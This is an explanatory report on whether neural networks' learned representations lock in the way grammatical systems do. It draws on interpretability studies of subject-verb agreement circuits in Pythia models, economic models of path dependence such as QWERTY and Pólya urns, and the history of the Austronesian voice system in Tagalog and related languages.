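# Do neural networks' learned representations lock in the way grammatical systems do?

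## What a network learns, what a grammar is, and the question

Some languages have kept unusual grammatical patterns for thousands of years. One explanation is that a language's vocabulary and its way of building words each make the other harder to change. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems, build up their internal structure step by step during training, and what forms early may limit what can form later. Whether anything like the linguistic explanation holds for networks is an open question.

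### Inside a language model

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in stages called layers. Each layer combines its incoming numbers using many adjustable values, called weights. The numbers that an input produces along the way are its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights start random. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm called gradient descent compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Whatever the model learns about English comes from repeating this adjustment over billions of words, since nobody writes rules of grammar into it.

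A sentence that begins "The key to the cabinet" needs *is*, and one that begins "The keys to the cabinet" needs *are*. To get both right, a model has to register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information past *cabinet*, and use it to choose the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pythia-1b, a small open model, does this. Each of Pythia-1b's 16 layers, numbered from 0, contains neurons, which respond to patterns at a single position in the sentence, and eight attention heads, which move information from one position to another.

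Yao and colleagues ran the model on a singular sentence but overwrote the activations of selected parts with their values from the plural version. If this shifted the model's prediction towards *are*, those parts carried the subject's number. They settled on ten neurons at the subject, one attention head in layer 13, and eight neurons in the last two layers, at the position just before the verb. The ten neurons respond strongly to plural nouns, the head carries the information forward, and the last eight neurons raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms. Overwriting these 19 parts alone had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The researchers chose the set partly by hand, and a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal, so this is the main route but probably not the whole mechanism.

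A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes something about its input. A feature is one property that the network represents, such as the subject's number in the example, and is usually modelled as a direction in the space of the network's activations. That model fits well here, since a single direction among the head's 256 dimensions carried nearly all of the head's effect. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. A feature's readout is the set of later weights that use it, here those of the final eight neurons. Neither a plural detector nor its readout helps the network choose the verb's form until the other is in place.

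The developers of Pythia saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout its training, and Yao and colleagues used them to watch the circuit form. At step 512 of 143,000, the model still favored singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 it handled 99% of the test pairs correctly. Its accuracy then changed little, ending at 94.8%, but the mechanism kept changing. Roughly 555 neurons at the subject accounted for half of the effect at step 2,000, compared with about 31 at the end. The head in layer 13 became the most important one only around step 18,000; before that, two heads in layer 15 contributed most.

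Yao and colleagues also examined ten runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, each with its own seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. At the end of training, the leading head's layer ranged from 16 to 23, the last layer. Only the layers are worth comparing between runs, because heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so head 4 in one run has no special relation to head 4 in another.

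Most models that people use have also been fine-tuned, or trained further on narrower data or goals, such as medical questions or helpful conversation. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and so from whatever circuits they contain.

Agreement is a convenient case because a few neurons do so much of the work. Often a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, because networks pack many features into overlapping directions, an arrangement that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats as the central obstacle to understanding them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second, separate network, which learns to rewrite the activations *x* of the first as a sum:

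x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b + ε

Each *v* is a fixed direction that stands for one candidate feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present in the input. *b* is a constant, and *ε* is the error, the part the tool does not reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the *f* values, so most of them are zero for any one input.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the tool to agreement in the still smaller Pythia-70m, using 64 candidate features for each dimension of the activations. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half of it required about 1,500 neurons. The difference may be partly due to how they chose the neurons, since Arora and colleagues later found neuron circuits just as small. In the experiments of Marks and colleagues, the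 error term also made up 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder may split one concept over several features or merge several concepts into one. The number of features counted in a network therefore depends partly on the tool.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a variant called the crosscoder. It learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once, which lets researchers follow a feature through training. In Pythia-1b, a feature for the word ending *-ists* contributed to agreement after 1 billion and 4 billion tokens of text, but much less after 286 billion. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as *reactions* and *performance*, gained most of its influence late in training.

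### Words and their forms

Endings of this kind belong to morphology, the system by which a language builds and changes words. In *walked*, the root is *walk*, which carries the core meaning, and *-ed* is an affix, a piece that attaches to a root. Here it marks the past tense. A word's paradigm is the full set of its forms. The verb *walk* has *walk, walks, walked, walking*, and *sing* has *sing, sings, sang, sung, singing*. A language's lexicon is its stock of words and roots, together with what speakers know about each.

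To form the past tense of *walk*, a speaker needs to remember only the root, because a general pattern supplies the ending. The ending's pronunciation depends on the verb's last sound, as in *loved*, *liked* and *hated*. *Sing* changes its vowel instead, so speakers have to remember either *sang* itself or that *sing* behaves like *ring* and *drink*. Part of English morphology therefore belongs to the lexicon, what people know about particular words.

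Researchers have long disagreed about how sharp the line is between rule and memory. On one view, the regular rule applies to any verb, whatever its sound, meaning or frequency, and children acquire it suddenly. McClelland and Patterson counter with evidence that acquisition is gradual and that both sound and meaning make a difference, as neural network models of the past tense predict. Racz, Pierrehumbert and colleagues describe cognitive models that treat the lexicon as a network, with words as nodes and similarities as links, but without the layers and weights of a neural network. In such models, *sang* gets support from *rang* and *drank*. Each verb that keeps the vowel change makes it easier to learn for the others, so each verb that switches to *-ed* leaves the rest slightly more likely to switch. English is not a strong example of persistence, though, since many of its old vowel-changing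 verbs did switch.

### Earlier comparisons

Researchers have used neural networks to study that loss. Hare and Elman (1995) trained a network on the verb classes of Old English, stopped before it had fully learned them, and used its output to teach a new network. The errors were mainly in rare verbs and verbs that sounded like few others. Over time these verbs moved to a more dominant pattern, much as they had in the history of English. *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology* (2018) examined how irregular forms become stable. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found a similar levelling over successive generations of language models, which produced forms such as *goed* and *swimmed* by the tenth generation.

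All of this work uses networks to study how a language changes as learners pass it on. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead applied historical linguistics to the training of a model. They traced the word *wait*, which many models write before they reconsider a step in their reasoning, using measures from research on how ordinary words turn into grammatical markers. In the open model OLMo-3, the word was nearly absent during pretraining, at no more than 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens, and rose to 4.03 after a middle stage of training whose data included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, rarely introduced it. In 17 of 18 runs from models without the word, it stayed nearly absent. This is good evidence that a habit of wording can come from an earlier stage of training, but the study concerns words in the output and does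 not establish what happened to the representations behind them.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, comes closer to the idea of lock-in but takes the analogy from evolution. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra said that small early events can "direct a model very strongly in ways that it can't recover from", but that early training sometimes matters much less than expected. Saphra's earlier essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, suggests that some features may depend on others that formed before them, as a complex eye depends on an earlier ability to sense light. Other features may be left over from early training and no longer useful, like the human tailbone.

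No one appears to have published a comparison of how grammars and neural networks' learned representations persist, so this report has to combine two literatures that developed separately.

### Three claims

Lock-in is path dependence in which a workable alternative exists but ordinary pressures no longer lead to it. Persistence alone is too weak a basis for comparing networks with grammars, because many things persist. To say that a network locks in is to make three claims: that more than one internal arrangement would work, that early events select one of them, and that its parts then hold each other in place. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

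If the task and the data allow only one good arrangement, every run will reach it, and no history is needed to explain why it persists. Equal performance cannot show whether this is the case, because two networks may reach the same result by different internal means. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the internal representations of networks from an open-ended evolutionary search with those of networks trained by gradient descent, on the simple task of generating a single image. The paper disputes the assumption that better performance must mean better representations.

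Even if several arrangements would work, training might not settle on one until late, or early differences might disappear as every run converges on the same one. Early selection means that a different seed, or different data in the first few thousand steps, would have produced a different final network even if the rest of training were unchanged. A single training run cannot show this, however closely we observe it.

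Even an arrangement that early events selected may last through inertia, because nothing pushes against it or because the adjustments late in training are too small to move it. The linguistic explanation requires more than inertia. The vocabulary and the morphology must hold each other in place, so that changing either one alone makes things worse. In a network, the counterpart might be a feature and its readout, each of which stops being useful if the other changes first. But parts can depend on each other in this way even when no alternative arrangement exists, in which case there is mutual reinforcement without lock-in.

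The evidence from the agreement circuit supports some of the claims better than others. The ten runs of Pythia-410m ended with their leading heads at different depths and a median accuracy of 91.7%, so more than one arrangement seems to work. How much that means depends on the level of description, since Tigges and colleagues had found that the algorithm in such circuits stays the same while the parts that carry it out change. In four of the ten runs, the head that led at step 2,000 still led at the end, as early selection would predict. In the other six, a different head had replaced it, though two of those runs had suffered sudden setbacks in training. Yao and colleagues' findings in Pythia-1b count against the claim that parts hold each other in place. Early in training, most of the circuit's neurons worked through a head in layer 15. As the head in layer 13 grew stronger, neurons began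 to work through both, and by the end most had switched to the layer 13 head, while the model still chose the right verb nearly every time.

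## What lock-in means and how to recognise it

Economists use lock-in to explain why an industry may keep a standard after the original reason for it has gone. In their best-known case, a keyboard and the skills of the people who type on it have to fit each other. A language's lexicon and morphology may depend on each other in a similar way, as may a feature in a neural network and its readout.

### Keyboards and typists

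David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the usual keyboard layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who filed for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals without typebars to jam soon appeared. Some used a layout called Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

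David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. An office gained more from a QWERTY machine if typists knew the layout, and typists gained more from learning it if offices owned the machines. QWERTY therefore became cheaper to use as its share grew. Relearning a layout was also expensive for typists, while manufacturers could by then change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the layout typists knew.

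Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a mathematical model of this kind of competition. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them initially prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. Puffert's survey of the field, *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical example. A buyer who prefers A initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and the values are reversed for the other buyers. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone.

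At first each buyer follows their own preference, so the lead wanders as it would in a series of coin tosses. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even buyers who prefer B get more value from A, so everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. A subsidy of 1 on B would win back a B-preferring buyer when the lead is 25, because that buyer gains only 0.5 by choosing A, but it would fail when the lead is 100 and the gain is 8. Arthur concluded that small subsidies fail after lock-in, while a large one may switch the whole market.

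### Whether the loser has to be better

David considered QWERTY the wrong standard. The main evidence came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which found that typists' faster work on the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. As Puffert recounts, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage for Dvorak of 2–6% at most. They also argued that a seriously inferior standard should not last, because the owner of a better one could sell it below cost at first and profit later. But they did not address David's account of how QWERTY won, which depends on who taught the early typists.

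In a later reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) argued that lock-in need not be wasteful. A system is locked in when it has entered a basin of attraction, a range of states that all lead to the same resting point, and only an outside force can get it out. That resting point may be the best available, no better than the others, or worse. In Arthur's example, driving on the left and driving on the right work equally well, but once nearly everyone drives on the right, no individual driver has reason to switch.

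The objection therefore weakens QWERTY as an example of a costly mistake, but it does not show that the keyboard market was free to change. Lock-in requires an alternative that works, even if it is no better. This criterion suits grammars because linguists have no agreed scale for ranking them from worse to better.

### Drawing from an urn

A Pólya urn is a simple model of how early chance events can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same color. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) uses the urn to separate several ideas that economists often treat as the same.

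On the first draw, each color has a probability of 1/2. If maroon comes up, the urn then holds two maroon balls and one brown, and the probability of maroon rises to 2/3. After a second maroon it is 3/4. After a third, the urn holds four maroon and one brown, so brown has a probability of 1/5. The probability of drawing maroon three times and then brown is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20

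If the brown ball comes first, the calculation is

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20

Both sequences leave four maroon balls and two brown, so they affect later draws in the same way. Over many draws, maroon's share settles at a value that may be anywhere between 0 and 1. The early draws matter most because each added ball changes the share more when the urn holds few. Page uses the term path dependence only for processes in which the order of events matters, so this urn doesn't qualify. It does qualify under the broader definition, which covers processes in which the order or the detail of earlier events may matter.

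The ordinary urn is still a poor model of lock-in, because nothing restores a colour's share after it is disturbed. If the urn holds 600 maroon balls and 400 brown, and someone adds 100 more brown ones, maroon's share drops from 60% to about 55% and on average stays there. The share was hard to move only because the urn already held so many balls. David had in mind a generalised urn with stronger reinforcement, in which one colour's share is certain to approach 100%, although nobody can know in advance which colour.

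Another of Page's urns, which has four colors, is closer to the linguistic explanation. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing a color makes that color slightly less likely next time, but one pair still grows at the expense of the other, as single colors do in the original urn. History can therefore matter even when no part reinforces itself, as long as different parts reinforce each other.

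### The definition and its lookalikes

Path dependence counts as lock-in only if there is a workable alternative that ordinary pressures no longer lead to. An alternative is workable if it does the same job about as well and would last under the same pressures. Ordinary pressures are those that already act on the system. For a language these are learning and everyday use, and for a network they are further steps of gradient descent on the same kind of data, but not an engineer overwriting the weights.

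A claim of lock-in also needs a time span. Page cites a theorem about processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules. If every state can eventually lead to every other, however improbable the route, the long-run pattern does not depend on history. Given unlimited time, random noise could free such a system from any state. But that may take far too long to matter, and a training run lasts only a limited time.

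A stable system is locked in only if it returns to its state after a push and has another state it could settle in. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when pushed, but it has nowhere else to settle. A marble on a sticky floor can settle anywhere, but it doesn't roll back after a push. A network that inertia holds in place late in training is like the marble on the floor.

Convergence on a single outcome can also look like lock-in. If each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite color, the urn approaches an even split whatever the early draws were. Real cases are harder to classify. Arthur suggested that gasoline cars beat steam cars because of a temporary lead between 1896 and 1898, and that steam, properly developed, might have been preferable. Page thinks gasoline would have won almost every time, because most Americans lived in the countryside and could easily carry fuel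 there in a can. Both accept that each technology improved with use, but they disagree about whether gasoline would have won if history had run again, which no one can test.

Linguists have a similar dispute over why some patterns recur across unrelated languages. According to Schmidtke-Bode (2019, *Introduction*), some linguists think that pressures all speakers share, such as ease of processing, draw languages towards the same structures. Others trace the patterns to the sources from which the structures developed. In some languages, for instance, a marker for the doer of an action appears only on inanimate nouns. Garrett's explanation is that the marker developed from an ending for instruments, which are usually inanimate. On that account, the restriction is left over from history, and its persistence does not show that it is useful now.

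Differences between networks trained from different seeds are weaker evidence of lock-in than they may seem. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow quickly, but the system need not settle into a stable state. Page treats this sensitivity as separate from path dependence. Two seeds may also produce networks that differ only in ways that further training could easily undo.

### Two parts that support each other

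A small model shows how mutual reinforcement produces lock-in. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any language or network. Let *x* be the share of a lexicon that fits an unusual grammatical system, and *y* the share of the morphology that fits it. Their rates of change are

x′ = x(1 − x)(y − c)

y′ = y(1 − y)(x − c)

The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) keep both shares between 0 and 1. The last factor in each equation sets the direction of change. The lexicon moves towards the unusual system when the share of the morphology that fits that system is above *c*, and away from it when the share is below *c*. The morphology depends on the lexicon in the same way. A higher *c* means a stronger pull towards the ordinary system.

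With c = 0.4, the model has two stable outcomes, one where both shares are 1 and one where both are 0. If a disturbance cuts both shares to 0.3, each is too low to support the other, and both fall to 0. If the disturbance instead cuts the lexicon to 0.05 and leaves the morphology at 0.95, the lexicon starts to recover at once. The morphology falls to about 0.87 before the lexicon passes 0.4, and then both return to 1.

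The boundary between the two outcomes passes through (0.4, 0.4). Elsewhere on it, *x* and *y* lie on opposite sides of *c* and satisfy

c ln x + (1 − c) ln(1 − x) = c ln y + (1 − c) ln(1 − y)

At *y* = 0.95, this gives *x* of about 0.011, so the lexicon could lose almost 99% of its fit and still recover, as long as the morphology stayed nearly intact.

Other explanations of persistence give a different last factor in each equation. If each part reinforced only itself, that factor would be (x − c) in the first equation and (y − c) in the second. If the unusual system were simply the best one, both factors would be positive constants.

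| Shares after the damage (lexicon, morphology) | Parts support each other | Each part supports itself | One best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.95 | both return to 1 | lexicon falls to 0, morphology returns to 1 | both return to 1 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | both fall to 0 | both fall to 0 | both return to 1 |

The distinctive sign of mutual support is therefore that the system recovers from severe damage to one part but not from moderate damage to both. To test for this, an experimenter would have to keep the damage to one part the same and vary only the state of its partner. Otherwise the result might reflect only the total damage, since the model recovers from (0.5, 0.5) as well as from (0.05, 0.95), where the total loss is the same.

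In the model, a system can also persist while becoming easier to destroy. If *c* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, a system with both shares near 1 stays there even though the pressure against it has doubled. But a disturbance that cuts both shares to 0.6 now destroys the system, which would have recovered before the rise.

### Eight strands of path dependence in training

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) asked how much the details of training shape the final network, and divided path dependence into eight strands.

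| Strand | Question |
|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | How much do final models differ when only the seed changes? |
| B. Sensitivity to the setup | How much do they differ when two laboratories follow the same broad approach with different details? |
| C. Distinct clusters | Do models fall into a few separate types, or spread along a range? |
| D. Stability of clusters | Does a model keep its type, recover from a small nudge and switch for good after a large one? |
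| E. Prediction from mid-training | Does the half-trained model reveal what the final one will be like? |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | Can a few special examples early in training change the final model? |
| G. Survival of circuits | Do early circuits last, or do later ones replace them? |
| H. Closed-form bias | Can researchers tell which of two solutions is likelier by inspecting them, without following training step by step? |

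A "no" to H indicates path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate C with a model that always stores the fact that apples are red either in two particular neurons or in one attention head, never in between. If D also holds, further training undoes a slight push from one arrangement towards the other, but a strong push switches the model permanently.

They suspect that the strands tend to occur together, but they offer no proof and say that the strands may vary separately. For example, if every run built the same circuit early and kept it, circuits would survive and the final model could be predicted from the half-trained one, but seeds would make no difference and nothing would be locked in. Runs might also differ for most of training until a late circuit replaced whatever each had built. In Pythia-1b, the model kept choosing the right verb while its leading attention head changed, so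 a behavior can stay stable in a network even when the circuit behind it doesn't survive.

C, D and F together come closest to lock-in. None of the eight examines whether parts hold each other in place. Hebbar and Hubinger mention a related possible cause of path dependence, which is that some features are hard to build because they consist of a chain of components that are not useful on their own.

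In the comments on the post, one reader was willing to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training runs replicate so well. Another replied that replication does not rule out path dependence. Nearly all random starts might lead to one outcome, with perhaps one in 10¹⁵ leading elsewhere, and a simple deliberate nudge could still reliably produce the rare outcome.

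The second reader gave an example from a small network, 500 neurons wide, that learned to separate two groups of points. Training with an L1 penalty, which adds a cost for the total absolute size of the weights, gave a different dividing line from training without one. The reader then applied the penalty for only about the first 100 steps, and the resulting line lasted for at least 5,000 steps of ordinary training. The first reader accepted that such a brief intervention could probably work but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference across normal training runs.

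Their disagreement is therefore mostly about which early events count. Varying the random seed shows which arrangements ordinary chance can produce, while interventions can reveal others that the network could reach. A network might be hard to move out of an arrangement that chance would almost never have produced. The L1 example supports the claim that early pressure can have lasting effects, at least in a toy network, but it is weaker evidence of lock-in. Once the network has separated the points well, gradient descent has little left to correct, so the line may have stayed in place because nothing pushed it. Testing for lock-in would require disturbing the line slightly to see whether it came back.

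### Four tests

The first three of these tests establish lock-in. The fourth shows whether mutual reinforcement is responsible for it.

1. **A workable alternative exists.** Researchers have to find or build a second arrangement that does the job about as well, and then check that it survives further ordinary training or use. Renumbering the attention heads does not count. The Ideal keyboard would pass, since manufacturers sold successful machines that used it.

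2. **Early events select between the alternatives.** The best evidence comes from changing something early, keeping everything afterwards the same, and comparing the outcomes. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) uses a related design, leading networks to learn the same three simple tasks by two different paths. Making the same change late in training shows whether timing matters. For QWERTY this test remains unsettled, because it depends on how much early typing instruction came from manufacturers and how much from independent schools.

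3. **The choice persists when the pressure changes.** Researchers can remove whatever first favored the arrangement, or add a moderate pressure towards the alternative. QWERTY outlasted the jamming typebars that had produced it. In a network, they also have to show that the weights can still change enough to learn other things. Otherwise inertia would explain the result.

4. **Removing one partner frees the other.** In the two-part model, a lexicon cut to 0.05 grows back, so the removal has to be complete or someone has to keep it up. With the lexicon held at 0, a morphology that starts at 0.95 falls to 0. Removing an unrelated part of similar size should have no such effect. Typewriters offer only a rough trial. By 1985 Apple's IIC computer had a switch that turned its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, which removed the hardware obstacle on that machine, but David doubted that many people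 would use it. If typists stay with QWERTY even then, the cost of relearning may be enough to hold them, without any help from the keyboards.

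## How vocabulary supports unusual grammar in Philippine languages and Arabic

Most languages of the Philippines, and several in Taiwan, have an unusual system of voice, the part of grammar that distinguishes *the child bought the flower* from *the flower was bought*. These languages belong to the Austronesian family. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Drummond (2023), in *The Origins of the Austronesian Voice System and Subject-Only Restriction*, report the system in nine of the family's ten primary branches and consider it uncontroversial that the common ancestor, Proto-Austronesian, had it too. Many related languages in Indonesia have lost it. Researchers can therefore compare languages that kept the system with relatives that lost it.

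### The four voices of Tagalog

English builds the passive from a plain voice, the active, by adding *was* and a participle. Tagalog has four main voices, none of which is plain in the way the English active is. The four sentences below, from Kaufman (2017), *Lexical category and alignment in Austronesian*, all use the root *bili*, 'buy'.

| Subject | English | Tagalog | Word by word |
|---|---|---|---|
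| Doer | The child bought a flower for the prisoner | *Bumili ng bulaklak ang bata para sa bilanggo* | bought-DOER / *ng* flower / *ang* child / for / *sa* prisoner |
| Thing | The child bought the flower for the prisoner | *Binili ng bata ang bulaklak para sa bilanggo* | bought-THING / *ng* child / *ang* flower / for / *sa* prisoner |
| Place or source | The child bought a flower from the prisoner | *Binilhan ng bata ng bulaklak ang bilanggo* | bought-PLACE / *ng* child / *ng* flower / *ang* prisoner |
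| Beneficiary | The child bought the prisoner a flower | *Ibinili ng bata ng bulaklak ang bilanggo* | bought-BENEFICIARY / *ng* child / *ng* flower / *ang* prisoner |

*Ang* marks the subject, *ng* marks other participants, and *sa* here follows the preposition *para*, 'for'. An affix on the first word identifies the subject's role: *-um-* for the doer, *-an* (here *-han*) for the place or source, *i-* for the beneficiary, and *-in* for the thing bought. The suffix *-in* is silent in *binili*. The *-in-* inside that word is a different affix, which shows that the event has begun.

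The suffix is audible in *bibilhin*, 'will buy', but the doer affix is silent in the matching doer form, *bibili*. Since each affix is silent in some forms, neither voice is the simpler one from which speakers build the other. A word also has only one voice affix.

### Kaufman's explanation

Daniel Kaufman (2009) argues in *Austronesian typology and the nominalist hypothesis* that words such as *binili* look like verbs but behave like nouns. After *ang*, each form of 'buy' names a participant. *Ang bumili* is the one who bought, *ang binili* is the thing bought, *ang binilhan* is the place of purchase, and *ang ibinili* is the person someone bought for. English has a few pairs like this, such as *employer* and *employee*. On Kaufman's account, a Tagalog sentence is built like *The students are Fred's employees* rather than *Fred employs the students*. The second sentence in the table would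 literally mean something like 'The flower was the child's bought thing'.

The main evidence is that *ng*, which is replaced by *ni* before a person's name, also marks possessors. *Sulat ni Juan iyan* means 'That is Juan's letter', and *Sinulat ni Juan iyan* means 'Juan wrote that'. The two sentences differ only in the affix *-in-*.

If the voice forms are nouns, their symmetry is expected, because neither *employer* nor *employee* is more basic than the other. The account also explains why Tagalog speakers can ask 'who?' about the participant marked with *ang*, but not normally about one marked with *ng*, so they have to use the doer voice to ask who bought the flower. If a doer marked with *ng* is a possessor, asking about it directly would be like saying *Whose did you see house?* in English.

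In the 2017 paper, Kaufman traces the system to the vocabulary. Tagalog roots do not divide sharply into words for things and words for events. On their own, *patay* means 'corpse' and *lakad* means 'a walk', but *pumatay* means 'to kill' and *lumakad* means 'to walk'. Voice affixes also attach to roots for things, so *langgam*, 'ant', can become a word meaning 'infested with ants'. An English verb such as *give* has places for a giver, a gift and a recipient. Kaufman argues that a Tagalog root has no such fixed places, so the voice affix has to supply them, and no voice affix is more basic than the others.

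Mamuju, an Austronesian language of Sulawesi in Indonesia, separates nouns from verbs. Its future marker can precede only a verb, and the ending for 'his' or 'her' attaches to *bau*, 'fish', but not to *langi*, 'swim'. Mamuju verbs also fall into distinct types, and the language no longer has the symmetrical voices found in Tagalog. In Tagalog, the roots for 'swim' and 'kill' take the same doer, thing and place affixes. In Mamuju, 'swim' takes a prefix that 'kill' cannot take, and only 'kill' takes prefixes such as *ku-*, 'I', for a doer who acts on something. Some Mamuju verbs, such as *tama*, 'enter', need no such affix.

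### How the system came apart

In 2009 Kaufman proposed a route from the Philippine system to the Indonesian one that begins with the loss of the linker, a short element that joins a noun to whatever describes it. In Tagalog, *ang malaking asong iyon*, 'that big dog', has the linker *-ng* after 'big' and after 'dog'. The same linker appears in *ang nakita kong aso*, 'the dog I see', so Tagalog joins descriptions by size and by event to the noun in the same way. Indonesian has no linker in *anjing besar itu*, 'that big dog', but requires *yang* in *anjing yang kulihat*, 'the dog that I see'. Words for events now need their own construction, which sets them apart as verbs.

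The linker could follow both doers and possessors, which had also been a clue that doers were a kind of possessor. As the linker disappeared, many languages began to mark the two differently. In Mamuju, *na-* before a verb means 'he' or 'she' as the doer, while *-na* after a noun means 'his' or 'her'. Kaufman lists six other Sulawesi languages, not all closely related, that also use prefixes for doers and endings for possessors.

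Once a language had a separate class of verbs, it could develop constructions that only verbs allow. One was a true passive, with the doer in a phrase like English *by my cat*, as in Makassarese *Nikokko'a' ri meongku*, 'I was bitten by my cat'. Because this doer is no longer a possessor, speakers of some languages, such as Sundanese, can move it to the front of the sentence. Another was the applicative, an affix that gives a verb an extra object. In Indonesian *Aku menuliskan kamu sajak*, 'I wrote a poem for you', the suffix *-kan* adds 'you' as an object while 'I' remains the subject. By contrast, the Tagalog affix *i-* can add a beneficiary only by making it the subject.

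Some of the old system survived these changes. Mamuju speakers can now put the doer first, so *Baco napatei Ali* can mean either that Baco killed Ali or that Ali killed Baco. Yet *Sema nakita Ali?* still means only 'Who did Ali see?', not 'Who saw Ali?'. Kaufman suggests that the word for 'who' contains an old subject marker, which preserves the restriction in questions. If so, this part of the system no longer depends on noun-like roots.

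The proposed route also has exceptions. Kaufman notes that Sarangani Manobo and Central Subanen, two Philippine languages, lost the linker but kept the voice system, while Toba Batak, in Indonesia, simplified its voices but kept the linker. He still considers the connection highly significant, though he does not count how many languages fit it. Losing the linker is evidently not enough to make the voice system collapse. Perhaps the shared marking of doers and possessors was enough to preserve it in the two Philippine languages, or perhaps the linker never mattered much.

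The Indonesian languages do not form a single branch of the family, so they cannot all have inherited the new system from one ancestor. Their shared series of changes would be good evidence that the parts depend on each other if each language had made the changes independently, but the languages also influenced one another. For example, Manggarai, Acehnese and several Sama languages seem to have borrowed their word for 'by' from Malay.

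Kaufman believes that language contact ultimately triggered the erosion, perhaps contact with speakers of non-Austronesian languages south of the Philippines. A locked-in system should withstand ordinary learning and use, so if it took contact to break the Philippine system, its history is compatible with lock-in. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Kaufman attributes the loss of the linker to natural erosion. If everyday speech could wear the linker away and the rest of the system then followed, the system was not locked in.

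### Rival accounts

Other linguists explain the four voices without noun-like roots. Edith Aldridge and others analyse Tagalog as ergative, meaning that 'the child' in 'the child walked' is marked like 'the flower' in 'the child bought the flower', not like the buyer. On this analysis, the thing voice is the ordinary transitive verb, the doer voice is an antipassive (a form that demotes the object), and the place and beneficiary affixes are applicatives.

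The ergative analysis explains why the first sentence in the table has 'a flower' and not 'the flower', since the objects of antipassives are typically indefinite. Tagalog speakers also cannot normally move a doer or object marked with *ng* to the front of a sentence, and Mayan and Inuit languages, which are ergative, have similar restrictions. Kaufman grants that these are strong arguments, but he objects that *-um-* also appears on verbs with no object to demote, such as 'walk' and 'rain'. And if *-an* and *i-* were applicatives, they should be able to combine with the transitive suffix *-in*, but they always replace it.

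Norvin Richards and Andrea Rackowski propose instead that the affix agrees with the grammatical case of the phrase marked by *ang*, much as an English verb agrees with its subject in number. This explains why nearly every verb has exactly one voice affix and why the affixes' meanings resemble those of cases in other languages. However, it requires Tagalog to have more cases than its three markers distinguish.

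*A Reexamination of the Philippine-Type Voice System* (Chen 2017) compares Tagalog with Puyuma, Amis and Seediq, three languages of Taiwan. Chen concludes that all four languages distinguish subjects from objects by case, as Latin does, but that a marker for the topic of the sentence hides the case of the phrase it marks. The voice affix agrees with that topic. If Chen is right, the four voices are equal because any participant can be the topic, and the system could last no matter what the roots were like.

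The history is also disputed. Kaufman builds on an older proposal that the voice affixes first formed nouns, and that these nouns later replaced the original verbs in most sentences. Robert Blust, a specialist in the family's history, pointed out that Proto-Austronesian also formed nouns for instruments by repeating the root's first consonant. These were plain nouns, whereas words with the instrument voice affix could show whether an event was complete. This difference is hard to explain if both devices formed the same kind of noun.

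Kaufman replies that the repetition originally meant habitual action. In Mayrinax Atayal, a language of Taiwan, it forms *papatiq*, 'pen', from *patiq*, 'write', but it also marks verbs for events that have not happened yet. He considers it a more serious problem that some languages preserve the original verbs in commands or after 'not', and that these verbs also mark their doers as possessors. On his account, these verbs were never nouns, so they should not mark their doers this way.

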